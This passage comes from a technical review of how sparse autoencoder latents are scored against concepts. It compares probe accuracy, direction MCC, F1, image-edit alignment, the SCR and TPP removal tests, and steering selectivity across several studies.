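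For each task, a k-sparse probe learned from up to 1,024 examples, and Chanin measured its accuracy on up to 3,000 others, half of them with the concept. Chanin then compared the SAEs' ranking by probe accuracy with their ranking by direction MCC, the average cosine similarity between latents and true features under one-to-one matching. In this table of rank correlations, 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated:

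| Task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

"Common" here means among the 4,096 most common features, which are roughly the ones that an SAE of this width could learn.

The best k depends on the concept. For example, suppose a concept is "feature A or feature B", and the two are equally common but never occur together. A perfect dictionary has one latent for each. On a balanced test set, its best single latent detects half of the positive cases with no false positives, for an accuracy of 0.75. A worse dictionary that has merged A and B into one latent scores 1.0, so a probe with one latent ranks the worse dictionary higher. With two latents, both dictionaries score 1.0.

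For a single feature, the risk is setting k too high. A dictionary that has split A into 16 equal pieces scores 0.53 with one latent, barely better than guessing, but 1.0 with 16. Something similar happened in the audit. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although their direction MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probe accuracy therefore barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones.

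The example doesn't explain why 16 latents should do better than four, since no task combines more than three features. The latents in these SAEs are imperfect, and a probe may need several of them for each feature. Combinations joined by "and" also behave differently. If feature B is active on only 2% of the inputs that lack the concept "A and B", the latent for B alone has an accuracy of 0.99.

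The differences at k = 1 could also be due to chance. Chanin's plots use only 15 of the 35 SAEs when k is not 16, and the table's values for k = 1 and k = 4 may also be based on only 15. With 15 SAEs, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, which includes 0.48. At k = 16, with all 35 SAEs, the gap between 0.49 and 0.87 is much less likely to be due to chance.

As a control, Chanin added tasks on single features that were too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. Accuracy on these tasks should be a poor measure of recovery, and its correlation with direction MCC was low, between 0.01 and 0.23. But in two variants of the data, one with more frequent features and one with more variable strengths, the correlation at k = 16 rose to about 0.7. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can detect a missing feature through latents for other features that tend to occur with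 it. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and four controls, so these correlations are rough estimates. Still, a good score with 16 latents doesn't show that any of them represents the concept.

### Direction MCC as a standard

These correlations can't show whether a concept spread over several latents counts as recovered, because direction MCC is itself a one-to-one score. Someone who accepts four latents as recovering one feature would choose a different standard, and the best k might then change.

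The correlations do change with per-latent F1, the SynthSAEBench score for whether latents fire at the right times:

| Task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Combination of common features | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

At k = 16, the SAEs that did better on single features tended to have slightly less accurate latents, probably because a probe's threshold is fitted and can filter out weak false firings. These firings also have little effect on direction MCC, which held steady or improved slightly as L0 rose, while per-latent F1 fell in four of the five designs. Part of the agreement between probe accuracy and direction MCC may therefore come from their shared insensitivity to weak false firings. F1 is also worth computing for anyone who plans to read latents' firings directly, without fitting a threshold.

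### Ranking similar SAEs

Designers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than these 35, so noise between runs matters more. For one public SAE, going from one latent to five cut the smallest reliable gap between two single-run scores from 0.035 to 0.012 in the default probe test. The same change raised the gap from 0.004 to 0.008 in sae-probes, which has many more datasets. Using more datasets therefore improves repeatability at least as much as using more latents does in the default test.

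Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they used at each training step. The default test's rankings of these SAEs at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, so changing k partly reversed the order. This is weak evidence of a real conflict, because two unrelated rankings of four items would disagree at least this much 38% of the time, and the correlation comes from one training run of each variant.

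The repeated runs are more informative. Chanin trained each variant three times and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the difference between variants:

| Test | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default probe test | 5% | 9% |
| sae-probes | 27% | 25% |

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. So sae-probes detected a real difference at both values of k, while the default test detected none at either. In the default test at k = 1, 71% of the variation came from the random seed used in training, and each of the three seeds produced a different winner. For comparing similar SAEs, the choice of test matters more here than whether it uses one latent or five.

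### Changing one attribute of an image

A latent can match a label without responding to the concept itself. In one SAE that Klotz and colleagues trained on image vectors, the best latent for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. The latent may have been responding to tennis in general. To detect such cases, they created pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute and checked whether the matched latents changed.

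In bird images, an image-editing model changed one attribute, such as a solid breast pattern to a spotted one, and kept the bird's pose and background. In images of everyday scenes, it removed every instance of one kind of object. A classifier and human reviewers filtered the results, leaving 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images. Some faulty edits remain among the bird images; in a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of pairs that the classifier had passed.

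The alignment score uses the latents that the matching step has already chosen for each attribute, either the single best latent or a set from matching pursuit. A set counts as on if any of its latents fires. The calculation has three steps:

1. For the attribute that the edit adds, score each pair +1 if the edit turns the set on, −1 if it turns the set off, and 0 if nothing changes. Average over pairs.
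2. Do the same for the attribute that the edit removes.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose 100 edits change "solid" to "spotted". The "spotted" set turns on in 60 pairs and off in 5, for an average of 0.55. The "solid" set turns off in 50 and on in 10, for an average of −0.40. The alignment score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things. An untrained SAE scored close to zero on both collections.

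Klotz and colleagues then compared alignment with the matching score, the F1 of the same latents after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. With vectors from the image model CLIP and sets of up to three latents, the two scores changed with width as follows:

| SAE design | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Both peak, then fall | Matching holds or rises, alignment falls in wide SAEs |
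| Top-K | Matching rises up to 2,048 latents, alignment peaks early and falls sharply | Matching rises, alignment falls in wide SAEs |
| Matryoshka | Both peak, then fall | Matching holds or rises, alignment rises up to 2,048 latents |
| JumpReLU | Matching dips, then rises, alignment stays roughly level | Matching rises, alignment falls only at 4,096 latents |

In several cases, a wider dictionary matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. This may be because having more latents to choose from makes it easier to find some that track what usually appears with a concept. But with DINOv2, the other image model, the declines were milder, and Matryoshka SAEs had their best alignment on birds at the largest widths.

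Across SAE designs and widths, matching and alignment correlated positively on the bird images, both for single latents and for sets of three. The correlation was strongest for sets chosen with β = 0.5, which favours precision. On the scenes, it was near zero for sets and negative for single latents. Choosing an SAE for scenes by its single-latent score would therefore tend to pick one with worse alignment, and choosing by the set score would be little better than guessing.

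This makes sets of three the better predictor in these data, but the alignment score also favours sets because, like F1, it penalises a latent for missing cases. If someone edited L words so that they no longer began with L, one of the four clean L latents would turn off in only a quarter of the pairs. Its score for removal could not exceed 0.25, even though it never fires on a wrong word. All four together would score 1.0.

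A good match also doesn't guarantee good alignment when both are measured on sets of latents. Klotz and colleagues tried another greedy search, which uses activation strengths instead of only whether latents fire. On scenes, in small and medium dictionaries, its sets of three latents matched the labels about as well as those from matching pursuit. But its sets had lower alignment at almost every width, for all four SAE designs. The comparison somewhat favours matching pursuit, because the alignment score, like matching pursuit, uses only whether latents fire.

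Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. The sets for those attributes still turned on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but about one in five bird sets changed when they should not have, perhaps partly because of faulty edits.

They describe alignment as causal, and it is causal in one direction, since changing the image changes the latents. This doesn't establish whether the latents affect what the model does next.

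### Removing a set of latents

Two SAEBench tests remove different numbers of latents and measure the effect on a classifier. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to recognise one attribute, such as a profession, from examples in which it always coincides with another, such as gender. The test then zeroes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

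In Chanin's synthetic version of the SCR test, the correlation between SCR and direction MCC fell from 0.65 with 10 latents removed to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect dictionary built from the true features.

The reversal at large N may come from fragmentation. In a perfect dictionary, the unwanted attribute occupies one latent, or two if the task combines two features. Removing 500 latents then deletes hundreds of unrelated features, possibly including the one the classifier depends on. Removing that many helps more when the dictionary has spread the attribute over many latents. If this explanation is right, SCR at large N gives SAEs higher scores for splitting concepts across latents.

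The other test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), zeroes the latents whose removal most harms a classifier for one feature and checks whether this harms classifiers for related features less. Its correlation with direction MCC was −0.03 at N = 10 and 0.60 at N = 500. But the correlation was higher for features that the SAEs were not expected to learn, at 0.42 and 0.71, so TPP seems to measure something other than recovery. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores at N = 500 fell during training. Chanin recommends against using either test.

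### Steering with one latent

SCR and TPP measure effects on a classifier, not on the language model. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured effects closer to the model's output in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

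The SAEs scored well on most purely correlational measures. Most latents were informative about a single concept, and all the latents together predicted every concept well. But completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents. Sparse probes generally gained little from using more than about 10 latents, though in ReLU SAEs they kept improving even with 50. A combined-set score would therefore have been much higher than a best-latent score.

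For each value of a concept, such as "science" for subject area, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on a classifier that reads the model's final layer. They set this latent to five times its highest value in the training data and measured how much the log-probability of every value changed. They summarised the result as selectivity:

selectivity = change in the target value / total change in the values of the other three concepts

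Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of language model, SAE design and training data, and 0.62 in the other. The denominator adds up seven to nine values, so selectivity would be only 0.11 to 0.14 if everything moved equally. At a selectivity of 0.30, each unrelated value moves about 40% as much as the target on average. Steering the latents therefore moved their targets more than unrelated values, but it also had large side effects.

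Setting a latent to five times its maximum may have exaggerated these effects, since ordinary text never activates it so strongly. The classifiers are a less likely cause, because each one performed at chance on the other concepts.

Another possible explanation is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are different from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found in a 2025 study cited by Mueller and colleagues. Best-latent F1 and combined-set F1 both identify latents that detect the concept, so adding more latents to the set won't necessarily solve the problem.

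Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents for different concepts at once. The combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means a perfect prediction. If the same holds for several latents of one concept, their side effects will add up too. Suppose two latents each raise the target by 1 and an unrelated concept by 0.5. Steering both raises the target by 2 and the unrelated concept by 1, so selectivity stays the same. Selectivity improves only if the side effects differ enough to cancel, for example if the second latent lowers the unrelated concept by 0.5.

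### Steering with a set

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested sets of latents on broader concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They ranked an SAE's latents by how well their activations matched the concept label and kept the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. They then sampled points from the span of these latents' directions and moved the model's activation part of the way towards each point.

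A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, read fluently and followed the original instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measured variety, such as whether the text mentioned many kinds of animal or only a few. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts:

| Method | Concept present | Variety | Overall |
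|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| One direction from labelled examples | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Best subspace from labelled examples | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

The single direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The SAE latents did not beat it, even though Appapogu and colleagues reported results for the best number of latents for each concept and the better of two sampling methods. The latents also did not produce more variety, although a set of latents should have an advantage there. For days of the week, the two methods scored within 0.02 of each other on three larger models, and the single direction scored much higher on Gemma-3-1B.

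These results don't show that sets of latents steer badly in general. The SAE samples were centred on zero, while the best subspaces were centred on the concept's average activation. Appapogu and colleagues found that the same subspaces did worse when centred on zero, so the centre accounts for much of their advantage. The researchers also chose latents by how well each detects the concept, and these may be the wrong ones for control. A fairer test would centre the SAE samples in the same way as the subspaces and choose latents by their effect on the output.

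### Different scores for detection and intervention

A combined-set score is useful for detection if it describes the detector that someone will use. If the detector combines three latents, its score should be the F1 of those three, with the same thresholds and the same rule for combining them. Adding a precise latent that catches a few more cases can only help. Chanin's results also favour reporting several set sizes, since nobody knows in advance whether a real model represents a concept as one feature or as a combination. If edited inputs are available, alignment can show whether the latents respond to the concept or to its surroundings.

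None of these experiments supports choosing latents for an intervention, individually or in sets, by F1 alone. Adding a latent can cause side effects that F1 doesn't measure. The right number of latents also depends on the intervention. Turning up one latent may be enough for steering, but removing a concept requires intervening on every latent that carries it.

Steering should be scored by the effect of the chosen latent, and removal by the effect of the whole set. Both scores should include effects on unrelated concepts. The selectivity ratio that Mueller and colleagues used for single latents would work unchanged for a set.
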